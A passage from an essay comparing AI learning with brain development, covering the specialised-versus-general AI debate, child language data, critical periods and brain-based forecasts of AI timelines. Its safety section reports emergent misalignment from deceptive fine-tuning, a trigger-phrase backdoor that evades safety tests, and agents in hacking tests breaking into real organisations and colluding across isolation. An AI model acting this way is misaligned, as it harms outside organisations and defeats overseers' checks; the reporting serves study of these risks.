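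Goldfeder and colleagues attribute the success of general models to specialisation inside them. Many large language models send each word fragment through only some of their weights, as the translation network with its thousands of experts did, and Goldfeder and colleagues take this as an admission that uniform generality doesn't work. Large models may well need internal divisions, but counting these as specialisation makes the case against general systems harder to test. They predict that a system for folding both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist at proteins unless it "internally recovers specialization". If such a system did match the specialist, they could say that it must have specialised internally. The fourth prediction concerned whether to build one system or many, and a model with internal experts is still one system, which its developers train as a whole.

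### The argument over whether people are general

The dispute about specialised AI has turned into one about whether human intelligence is general. In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that the idea was "complete BS". He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to think about. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes both positions.

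LeCun's favourite evidence that human intelligence is specialised is chess. Playing well requires searching through a huge number of possible continuations, and people lack the memory for it. Goldfeder and colleagues add that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They also mention Moravec's paradox, which is that chess is easier than walking for machines but harder for people. People evolved to be good at what kept their ancestors alive, and they mistake this for being good at everything.

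Hassabis thinks LeCun has confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean doing well at every possible task. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from, but he thinks brains and foundation models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers both to be approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation a program can describe. He also finds it remarkable that people invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

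In reply, Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, and say that it would make little difference if they were, because a person with limited time and memory can deal with only a tiny share of possible problems. Ten on-off switches, for example, have 1,024 combinations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules that give a yes or no answer to every combination, a number with 309 digits. But nearly all of these rules are arbitrary lists of answers, so being unable to learn them is not much of a handicap.

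Hassabis's argument also has a gap, because we can't infer much about how quickly a machine will learn a new job from what it could compute with unlimited time. A cheap laptop is about as close to a Turing machine as a brain is, and nobody thinks that makes it generally intelligent.

*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more sensibly that generality comes in degrees. People cannot learn everything, but they are vastly more general than Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. All of LeCun's examples are compatible with this view.

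The two sides also disagree less on practical matters than their language suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace artificial general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it picks up new skills. So they reject breadth as a goal but keep learning ability and adaptability. A system that can become a specialist in almost anything is much closer to a pluripotent cell than to a neuron, despite the paper's title. In his interview with Manyika, LeCun advises scientists to pretrain a generic model on data from many sources and fine-tune it for a particular experiment.

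Hassabis does not think that general AI has arrived either. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" it, and both he and LeCun doubted that large language models alone would lead to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

Advocates of general systems and of specialised ones both cite the brain. Hassabis takes it as proof that a general learner can exist. Goldfeder and colleagues describe it as "a system of systems" and conclude that no single system will adapt as people do. A brain can be both a general learner and a system of systems, so a developer cannot tell from either description whether one large model will do a job better than several small ones. The contest scores are better evidence on that question.

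### Would narrow systems be safer?

Miller's worry about general AI doesn't have to depend on the comparison with cancer. A system that understands chemistry, programming and human vanity can combine that knowledge in ways its owners never thought of, and if they block one route to its goal, it can look for another, whereas a protein model has no other routes to look for. Von Wendt's argument that narrow systems lack a picture of themselves in the world also suggests that they are safer. If general systems did turn out to be more dangerous, that would be a good reason to prefer narrow ones even where they work less well.

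Drexler suggested separating what a system knows from what it does. A translation system can benefit from knowing about almost everything, because a text may cover any subject, but its task is still only to translate. On this view, developers should restrict a system's task rather than its knowledge. He acknowledged that services with limited tasks could still help malicious people, and that someone could combine them into a dangerous agent.

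His suggestion matters because most specialised language systems today are general models with extra training, and that training can affect behaviour far outside the speciality. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for programming help with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect was weaker in the other models they tested and on a wider range of questions.

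Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same faulty code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not turn hostile, so the faulty code alone was not the cause. The hostility seems to have depended on the assistant deceiving the user. This fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues, in which fine-tuning makes some characters more likely than others, since a character who secretly sabotages a customer's program may well be unpleasant in other ways. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. It gave hostile answers to requests with the phrase but otherwise seemed normal, so a safety test that left out the phrase would have missed the hostility.

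Miller could fairly reply that none of these models was narrow. GPT-4o was able to express such nasty views because it could still discuss philosophy after its training on bad code, which a system like AlphaFold can't do. The experiment therefore doesn't refute his claim that narrow systems are safer, but it counts against a common way of applying it. A company that fine-tunes a general model for a single job has not turned it into a narrow system, and can't assume that the training will affect only how the model does that job.

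Specialised models built from the same base model may also share its faults. If a hospital uses one such model to read letters and another to check prescriptions, both could easily make the same mistake, so one may not catch the other's errors.

In 2026 general agents caused harm outside the tests their developers had set up. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to find out how the test was scored. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models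 had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These cases are good evidence that general agents can be dangerous, but much weaker evidence that generality makes them dangerous, because nobody gave a narrow system the same tools and instructions. The developers had set the agents hacking tasks, and the barriers around the tests had failed. About 500 of the agents in the Hugging Face case did not join in, and they were presumably as general as the 700 that did. Most companies now use general models as agents, so most incidents with agents would involve general models even if narrow systems were just as risky.

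The incidents have not changed LeCun's mind. In an interview about them, he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He has long held that intelligence does not make a system want to dominate. LeCun and Miller both recommend specialised AI, but LeCun does so because he thinks it will work better, while Miller does so out of a fear that LeCun does not share.

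Testing the fifth prediction on hacking would require a narrow system as skilled as the general agents, which would be hard to build. Breaking into an unfamiliar company's computers can involve reading its documentation, guessing how its staff name their files and writing a convincing email, and a system that had learned to do all this might no longer be narrow. If so, a developer who made an agent safer by narrowing it would also make it worse at such work.

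## What brain development says about learning machines

Hassabis treats the brain as proof that a general learner can exist. People who compare training with brain growth also hope to learn how much a learning machine needs to start with and how much experience it needs afterwards. If brains get most of their abilities from experience, a simple learning method with enough data might give a machine similar abilities. But if genes supply most of what matters, a network that starts from random weights lacks something a newborn already has.

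### One learning method for the whole cortex

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of a mammal's brain, and people do most of their complex thinking with it. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that it has much the same layered structure everywhere, whether a patch deals with touch, sight or speech. He proposed that all the patches perform the same basic operation and differ mainly in the input they receive.

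Experiments on ferrets supported him. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the relay station that normally passes sound to the auditory cortex. In 2000 they reported that cells in the rewired auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then tested whether such ferrets could see with their auditory cortex. They had rewired only one side of each brain. Using the normal side, they taught the ferrets to respond one way to a light and another way to a sound. When they then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets responded as they would to a light, not a sound. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

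*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), an essay by Jacob Cannell on the forum LessWrong, used the ferret experiments in an argument about AI. Cannell favoured the view that genes supply a learning method, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that experience supplies nearly everything else. He contrasted this with the view that the mind is a collection of specialised programs that evolved for problems such as recognising faces and avoiding predators. He also cited blind people who find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in the visual cortex. He concluded that simple learning methods with enough data could lead to general AI, and were "perhaps the only viable path" to it.

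This has held up well as a forecast about engineering. Developers now use the transformer, the network design behind most language models, for images and protein structures too. But that success is direct evidence about transformers, and it would be equally strong evidence if the cortex had turned out to be a collection of specialized parts.

One reader of Cannell's essay objected that specialised regions appear in nearly the same places in different people, and even in different species. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to recognise faces, and some newborn mammals can do complicated things straight away. The reader thought any general learning system was probably an inefficient backup for specialised ones. Cannell replied that damage to hardware also damages whatever software it has learned to run, so the effects of injuries fit both views. He considered the rewiring experiments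 decisive, at least for the cortex.

The rewiring experiments explain how the same regions could appear in the same places across brains without much innate specialisation. The optic nerve leads to the same place in every healthy brain, so the cortex that receives its signals will learn to see. However, genes determine where the nerve goes. The rewired ferrets' blurrier vision may also mean that visual cortex has some innate advantage at vision, although Cannell suggested that crude surgery could be the cause. The experiments show that one patch of cortex can take over another's work, but since ferrets normally see anyway, they do not show that the cortex's learning method can master any task.

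Competent newborns are easier to explain if only part of the brain learns. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, that divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The steering subsystem is mostly innate. It handles reflexes that an animal needs from birth and has its own simple visual system, which can detect faces and threats before the cortex has learned what a face is. It also sends the reward signals the cortex learns from. People and squirrels have broadly similar learning machinery, but the rewards draw people's attention to faces and voices and squirrels' attention to acorns.

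The details of Byrnes's theory are far from established, but the essay cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the regions he assigns to steering. One would expect this if evolution had put most of its specialised design there. If he is right, a uniform cortex is encouraging only about learning methods, because a machine would also need the right training signals to learn what a person learns, and those may be hard to design. The ferret experiments don't show how hard that would be, because the animals' steering systems were intact.

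### What fits in a genome

In a 2019 paper, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Animals are born with highly structured brains, he wrote, and this structure lets them learn quickly. The genome has to specify that structure but is much too small to list a brain's connections, a constraint he called the genomic bottleneck.

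A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, since 2³⁷ is a little over 10¹¹. A list that gave the target of every synapse would therefore need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four possibilities and takes 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A list of every synapse in a human brain would be about 600,000 times too long to fit. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A list of its synapses would take roughly 60,000 bits and would easily fit in its genome, which can hold about 200 million.

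Cannell used the same shortage of space to argue for learning. He reasoned that as brains grew, evolution had to switch from specifying individual connections to specifying whole modules, which grow by repeating a simple pattern. The first area of the human visual cortex contains about 200 million neurons, but its size is no reason to think it needs more genetic instructions than a smaller area. In his view, the details have to come from experience. Zador concluded from the shortage that evolution had compressed the details into good rules for wiring a brain.

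The arithmetic only sets an upper limit, so it isn't enough to decide between them. The genome also has to build the rest of the body, which leaves less than 750 megabytes for the brain. But short rules can do a lot. A program that defines and trains a small language model may take only a few hundred lines, not counting the standard software it uses. By that measure, even 1 per cent of the genome could hold far more initial structure than engineers usually give a network.

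Zador's argument is a good reason to expect less of a machine that has to learn everything from scratch, but a weaker reason to expect less of AI in general. Zador thought the genomic bottleneck suggested a way to build networks that learn fast. Software also avoids the bottleneck, because a developer can copy all of a model's weights into the next system, whereas animals cannot inherit the connections their parents learned. GPT-3's weights take up over 450 times as much space as a human genome.

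### Half a million times as many words

Children learn to talk from far less language than models need. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) cites an estimate that children hear 13,000 words a day, or about 19 million in four years. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) gives about 10 million a year. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that several studies suggest children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

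The developers of the most capable models seldom publish how much text they use for training, but Alibaba reported training Qwen3, a family of models it released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. That is about 27 trillion words, using the common rule of thumb for English of three-quarters of a word per token.

| Learner | Words | Multiple of a five-year-old's |
|---|---|---|
| Child of five | 50 million | 1 |
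| BERT (2018) | 3.3 billion | 66 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | about 1 trillion | about 21,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | about 27 trillion | about 540,000 |

The estimates for children differ by about a factor of two, which is tiny compared with a factor of half a million. People who expect less of AI infer from the larger gap that current networks have a much worse method of learning than brains do, and will do badly wherever examples are scarce.

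Some of the gap exists because a model has to learn much more than a child does. Qwen3 was trained on text in more than a hundred languages, along with computer code and a great deal of science, whereas a five-year-old has mastered the grammar of one or two languages and has little specialized knowledge.

Words are also only part of a child's experience. In 2024 LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the total is

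16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

At two bytes per token, Qwen3's training text is about 7 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has taken in about sixteen times as much data. This comparison overstates how much information the child gets from vision, because much of what a child sees is repetitive, such as a bedroom wall viewed for a minute. Blind children also learn to speak fluently, so whatever makes children efficient at learning language can't depend mainly on vision.

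### Does pretraining replace evolution?

The best-known reply to the data comparison is that it counts the child's data only from birth. A newborn's brain is already the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a network starts with random weights and has to make up the difference during pretraining.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a version of this reply in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He acknowledged that models need far more text than people, which he called a puzzle. He suggested that pretraining falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning. A model's use of the material in its prompt would then correspond to learning on a shorter timescale, and he pointed out that models can adapt well to a long prompt.

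Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, told Patel in 2025 that he was wary of comparing models with animals. A zebra can run within minutes of birth, without having learned to by trial and error. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train networks to imitate text that people have put on the internet, which Karpathy said produces something more like ghosts than animals. He still compared pretraining with evolution, but called it "crappy evolution". He thought pretraining gives a model both general ways of solving problems and a huge store of facts, and suspected that the facts sometimes get in the way.

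The comparison is weakest for those facts. The genome has no room for an encyclopedia, so evolution passed on mostly ways of building and teaching a brain. Pretraining doesn't have this constraint, and much of what it stores in the weights is information a person would have to look up.

The reply can also excuse too much. Nobody knows how to express evolution's experience as a number of words, so any amount of training text could count as catching up. The reply becomes testable if it includes a claim about how the model learns after pretraining. If pretraining plays the role of evolution, a pretrained model should need about as few examples as a person to learn something that was not in its training data. An engineer could test this with an invented language or an unfamiliar game, and if the model still needed thousands of times more practice than people, the reply would have failed. The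 number of words a model is trained on in pretraining is poor evidence about its learning ability, which has to be measured directly.

### A contest with a child's supply of words

The BabyLM Challenge approaches the data gap by giving models about as many words as a child gets. Since 2023 its organisers have invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller category. Entrants may choose their own text within these limits.

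BLiMP, a common test of the results, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best model in the contests and related experiments that Bazin and colleagues reviewed was GPT-BERT, a hybrid that learns both to fill in blanks and to predict the next word. It scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after training on 100 million. Individual people agree with the answer key on close to 90 per cent of the pairs, and their majority vote agrees with it on 96 per cent.

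So a model can learn most common grammar from roughly as much language as a child hears. The factor of half a million is far larger than a network needs for this part of language.

Models did much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, although "is" comes first. The rule depends on sentence structure, not word order. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky have long argued that children hear too few examples to work out such rules without innate help. On a test of such constructions, a version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent, and it did hardly better than chance at forming questions. Training on 50 million words did not help.

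Researchers interpret these results differently. Wilcox et al. (2025), who organised the first contest, wrote that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in ways that resemble human learning. Bazin and colleagues point out that no model trained on up to 100 million words consistently matches people, and they reject the claim that language models have refuted Chomsky's argument. They add that the failures do not prove him right either, since a better learning method might succeed.

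The contests are also more lenient than childhood, because a model can read the same text many times. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that entries using more computation tended to score higher in the 2024 contest, and that some entrants had repeated their data hundreds of times. Since 2025 the limit has been ten passes. Ten passes through 100 million words still add up to a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once and can return to it only in memory.

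If childhood were a good guide to training networks, making the training more childlike should have helped. The results are not encouraging:

- Text made up of conversations with children gave no consistent advantage. Versions of GPT-2 that learned from 4.3 million words of such conversations scored the same on BLiMP as versions that learned from Wikipedia.
- Putting simple sentences before complicated ones did not reliably improve scores.
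- Models that learned from pictures as well as text failed to beat the organisers' own baseline models, and those that interacted with a teacher model did not beat the best text-only entries.

A more hopeful participant in the 2024 contest wrote in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* that some inspiration from how people acquire language can improve learning. The failures may also reflect how crudely the experiments imitate childhood, since captioned photographs are a poor substitute for time with a parent in a kitchen. But the largest gains so far have come from changing the networks and their training objectives, approaches that researchers would have tried first even if they had ignored child development.

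### Learning words in a different order

A model could need more data than a child and still gain abilities in the same order. If it did, parents' knowledge of children would help forecast AI progress, because an AI system with the abilities of a three-year-old would presumably gain those of a four-year-old next.

Chang and Bergen tested this for vocabulary. They trained four language models, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT, and tracked 611 words from a standard checklist that parents use to report what their children say. At about 200 points during training, they measured each word's surprisal, the usual prediction loss in bits. A word counted as learned when its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reached. If guessing gives 15 bits and the model eventually gets "walk" down to 5, it has learned "walk" when it reaches 10. For children,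 a word counted as learned at the age when half of them say it.

| Property of a word | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Learned slightly earlier | Learned much earlier |
| Concrete, such as "ball" | Earlier | No effect |
| Long | Later | Earlier |
| Occurs in long sentences | Later | Later in three of the four models |
| Noun | Before verbs and adjectives | After them in two models, no difference in the other two |

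Word frequency alone accounted for 91 to 94 per cent of the variation in when the models learned words, compared with about 1 per cent in children. "The" is among the most common English words, but toddlers say "ball" long before "the", probably because they can see a ball and want it.

The comparison is imperfect because the models were trained on books and Wikipedia, with sentences averaging about 15 tokens, while the recorded speech to children averaged fewer than five. Saying a word also requires more than predicting it. These differences could account for some of the mismatch, but they probably don't explain why concreteness had no effect on the models.

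Most five-year-olds who can explain a joke can also put on a coat. But a language model's abilities depend on what its training text contains and what its training rewards, so success at something children learn late is no evidence that it can do what they learn early. This counts strongly against forecasts that treat AI systems as children of a certain age.

### Do networks have critical periods?

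Critical periods seem to affect language as well as kittens' eyesight, since people who start a second language after childhood seldom speak it like natives. If neural networks had similar periods, developers would have to get the early training data right, and a finished model might never master some new kinds of work.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated a childhood cataract. They trained networks to recognise objects in 32-by-32-pixel pictures, but for the first part of the training they shrank each picture to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. They then switched to sharp pictures for another 160 epochs (passes through all the training data), so every network got the same amount of training on sharp pictures, however long it had spent on blurred ones.

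If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and in the worst cases it made three times as many errors as a network that had seen only sharp pictures. When the blur lasted just 40 epochs, the damage was greatest if it began around epoch 30, while the network was improving fast, and there was little or none if it began late. Both patterns resemble those in kittens.

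Other kinds of bad early training did less harm than blurring. Networks first trained on upside-down pictures or wrong labels soon caught up. Even random noise, which contains no information about the world, did less damage than blurred pictures. Achille and colleagues think this is because networks trained on blurred pictures wrongly learn that there is no fine detail to look for. Similarly, animals raised in complete darkness keep some of their flexibility for longer than those raised in the light.

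To find a cause, they measured how sensitive the network's output was to small changes in its weights. For a single weight, the effect is approximately

change in output ≈ *F* × (change in weight)²

where *F* is a quantity called the Fisher information. A weight with a low *F* contributes little, and a developer could remove it without much effect. The total rose steeply early in training and then fell, even as the network continued to improve slowly, and the network was most vulnerable to blur at about the time of the peak. Long exposure to blur left the network relying on its last layers, since the middle layers had no detail to work with. When sharp pictures arrived too late, this arrangement hardly changed.

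These networks have no chemical signal to end a critical period, so one can arise from learning alone. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) used second languages to examine whether learning always produces one. They trained versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, each with somewhat over 100 million weights, on 600 million tokens of German or Finnish and 600 million of English. Some models learned both languages together, like a child in a bilingual home, while others finished six epochs of the first language before starting the second, like an adult emigrant.

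People learn a second language better when they start early. The models that started English late did at least as well at it as those that had learned both languages from the beginning, and perhaps slightly better. They also forgot their first language almost completely, which young children can do but adult emigrants do not. People whom French families had adopted from Korea as children, some as old as eight, no longer recognised Korean as adults. The models remained like young children in this respect even with longer training, since they still forgot their first language when training on it was extended from 6 epochs to 48.

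Constantinescu and colleagues could produce something like the human pattern by adding a penalty once the first language was complete:

loss = (loss on the second language) + λ × (penalty for changing weights that the first language relies on)

With a larger λ, the model retained more of its first language and learned less of the second. Keeping performance in the first language at its original level raised the loss on the second by about 1.5, which multiplies perplexity by roughly 4.5. The researchers conclude that critical periods are not an inevitable result of learning. Their results fit the idea that the human brain has a built-in schedule for becoming less flexible, but do not prove it.

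The two experiments are compatible. Blurred pictures lack the detail that a network's middle layers need to learn from, while German and English have much in common, and even Finnish text teaches a model to keep track of words over a long sentence. A change of language may therefore be more like turning the pictures upside down than blurring them. Size could also matter, since the image networks were small, and Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that large networks have enough spare capacity to avoid getting stuck.

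Language learning therefore gives little support to the forecast that AI will become set in its ways, as an adult brain does. The models instead changed too easily. Networks trained on thousands of tasks in a row can lose plasticity, but they lose it gradually and not at a fixed stage of development. The blur experiment gives developers a reason to care about the quality of early training data, although they can go back to an earlier copy of the model if something goes wrong.

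### Watching a small model develop

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from biology rather than a conclusion. Biologists who study embryos measure which genes are active in thousands of cells, then map the cells so that those with similar activity are close together. Maps from successive days show groups of cells separating into tissues. Wang and colleagues wanted similar maps of a network during training.

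Their model was tiny, with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads. In their version of the comparison, a cell is a short piece of text together with the token that follows it, and gene activity is a set of 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one for each head. To estimate one, they made many small random changes to a head's weights, favouring changes that did little harm to the model overall. They then checked whether the changes that raised the model's average loss also raised its loss on that particular token:

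susceptibility = −covariance (change in average loss, loss on this token minus average loss)

The covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. A negative susceptibility therefore suggests the head helps predict the token, and a positive one suggests it hinders the prediction. UMAP, a standard program, turned each list of 16 numbers into a point on a map.

The finished map was long and thin, and Wang and colleagues named it the "rainbow serpent" after the coloured bands that different kinds of token formed along it. Early in training there were no clear bands. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500 the serpent thickened, as tokens that repeat an earlier sequence moved to one side. The model developed its induction circuit during this period. The circuit is a group of heads that detect when a phrase such as "the cat" has occurred before and predict that it will continue in the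 same way. Researchers already knew about it, so its appearance helped check the method. The map also had a fin made of blank spaces that followed other blank spaces. Wang and colleagues inferred from the fin that the model had learned to count blank spaces, which nobody had noticed before.

Three more models of the same design, with different starting weights and a different order of training text, developed maps of much the same shape, although different heads produced them. That regularity would justify a modest prediction about a fifth model.

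The biological vocabulary supports few further conclusions. The serpent's back and belly are directions on a chart, and UMAP can distort distances. The fin is probably due largely to how this model's software splits text into tokens, which produces many separate spaces. The "cells" in this mapping are pieces of text, which never divide or commit to a fate, so the maps are not evidence that a model differentiates as an embryo does. They describe how a model handles text and do not measure how well it performs any task. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the method will reveal anything useful in larger models.

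## Forecasts based on the brain, and how they turned out

Some forecasters have used the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive. They start with a biological quantity, usually the brain's storage or computing power, estimate when computers will match it, and assume that a machine with those resources will soon do what a brain does. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out and give the right date, so a forecast's reasoning needs checking as well as its result.

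### Turing's billion bits and the Navy's "embryo"

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer could imitate a person in typed conversation well enough that, after five minutes, an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling which was which. Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing preferred the low end, thought most of the storage held visual impressions, and guessed that 10⁹ bits would be enough for conversation.

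Turing was right about the hardware. A good home computer in 2000 had 128 megabytes of memory, or about a billion bits, but no program of the time came close to passing his test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which questioners talked to a person and a machine at once. When the models had instructions to play a character, questioners took GPT-4.5 for the person 73 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 for the person 56 per cent. Llama's 405 billion weights take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at two bytes each. So a machine passed about 25 years late and with thousands of times the storage he predicted, although a smaller model might have passed too.

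Turing also estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand bits a day as he did, would need fifty years to write a billion-bit program by hand. He suggested building a "child machine" and educating it instead, and compared a child's brain to a new notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets. His argument about labour was sound, and developers now train their systems instead of writing in knowledge by hand. The notebook comparison was a weaker guide, since models need far more text than children do.

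In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed reporters the perceptron, a simple neural network. In the demonstration, a computer learned to tell left from right after fifty attempts. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the New York Times called the perceptron "the embryo of an electronic computer" that would one day walk, talk, see, write, reproduce and be conscious. The US Navy, which paid for the work, expected a version that could read and write within about a year, for $100,000.

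An embryo grows into an adult on a schedule, using instructions it already contains. The perceptron had no such instructions, and its development depended on better training methods, enormous amounts of digital text and much faster chips, none of which existed. By 1971 most AI researchers had turned to rules written by hand. Today's language models descend from Rosenblatt's approach, so the Times was right that it would be developed further, but the comparison to an embryo gave no basis for predicting when.

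### When computers matched the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec had an actual number. In a 1988 book he estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to do the work of the retina, the best understood part of the nervous system. He multiplied by 10,000 to scale this up to a whole brain:

10⁹ × 10⁴ = 10¹³ calculations per second

He extrapolated from the trend in computer speeds and expected supercomputers to reach this level by about 2010 and home computers by 2030, with human-level machines to follow.

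The hardware arrived sooner than Moravec had forecast. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 3 × 10¹³ operations per second in 2002, and by 2017 a graphics card costing $700 could do 10¹³. Yet in 2010 computers still struggled to name the objects in a photograph. Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run a brain, but not the computation needed to find the right program. In 1988 few people in AI expected training to take far more computation than running the trained program.

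Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, counted connections instead. In 2001 he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His figure was 2,000 times Moravec's, but he expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023, seven years before Moravec's date for home computers, because he assumed that progress would speed up. In 2023 the best graphics card for home use cost $1,600 and did about 8 × 10¹³ standard operations per second, roughly 240 times too few. Kurzweil also predicted that a machine would pass a demanding version of Turing's test by 2029, a date that has not yet arrived.

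### Cotra's six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to correct Moravec's omission by estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model. Transformative AI, or TAI, is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that a forecaster uses to estimate what AI will need.

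She estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, because engineers' designs in 2020 seemed less refined than the brain's. To estimate the number of weights, she considered how often the model would use each one. Synapses fire between about 0.1 and 2 times a second, people read about four words a second, and a fighter pilot can react in a tenth of a second. These figures suggested between 0.1 and 10 passes through the network per second. Existing networks performed between 1 and 100 operations per weight on each pass. She settled on about 30 operations per weight per second, which gave 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

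The training computation then follows from

training computation = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F* is the number of operations the model does while processing one second's worth of human experience. *P* is the number of weights, and *KP*^α is the number of training examples a model of this size needs, with *K* and α estimated from existing networks. *H* is the effective horizon, roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model improved it. If *F* is 10¹⁶ and the model needs 10¹⁵ examples, the total is 10³¹ operations when *H* is one second and 10³⁸ when *H* is 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months.

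Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that answers customer service calls can learn from a few words at a time. But a model that could transform the world might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations, and feedback on those could take years.

The brain-sized network accounts for three of her six anchors, one each for short, medium and long horizons. The figures here are from a 2022 guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI:

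| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes, with feedback over years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
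| Brain-sized network, long horizon | Feedback within about 30 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are much too low | higher | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm. If each did 10,000 operations per second, they would perform about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations in a billion years. The anchor at the low end counts only the computation of a single human brain over 32 years. The two anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, although both estimate how much computation "trained" the human brain.

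Cotra then projected when somebody could afford each amount of computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. This gave about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

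### Passing the lifetime anchor

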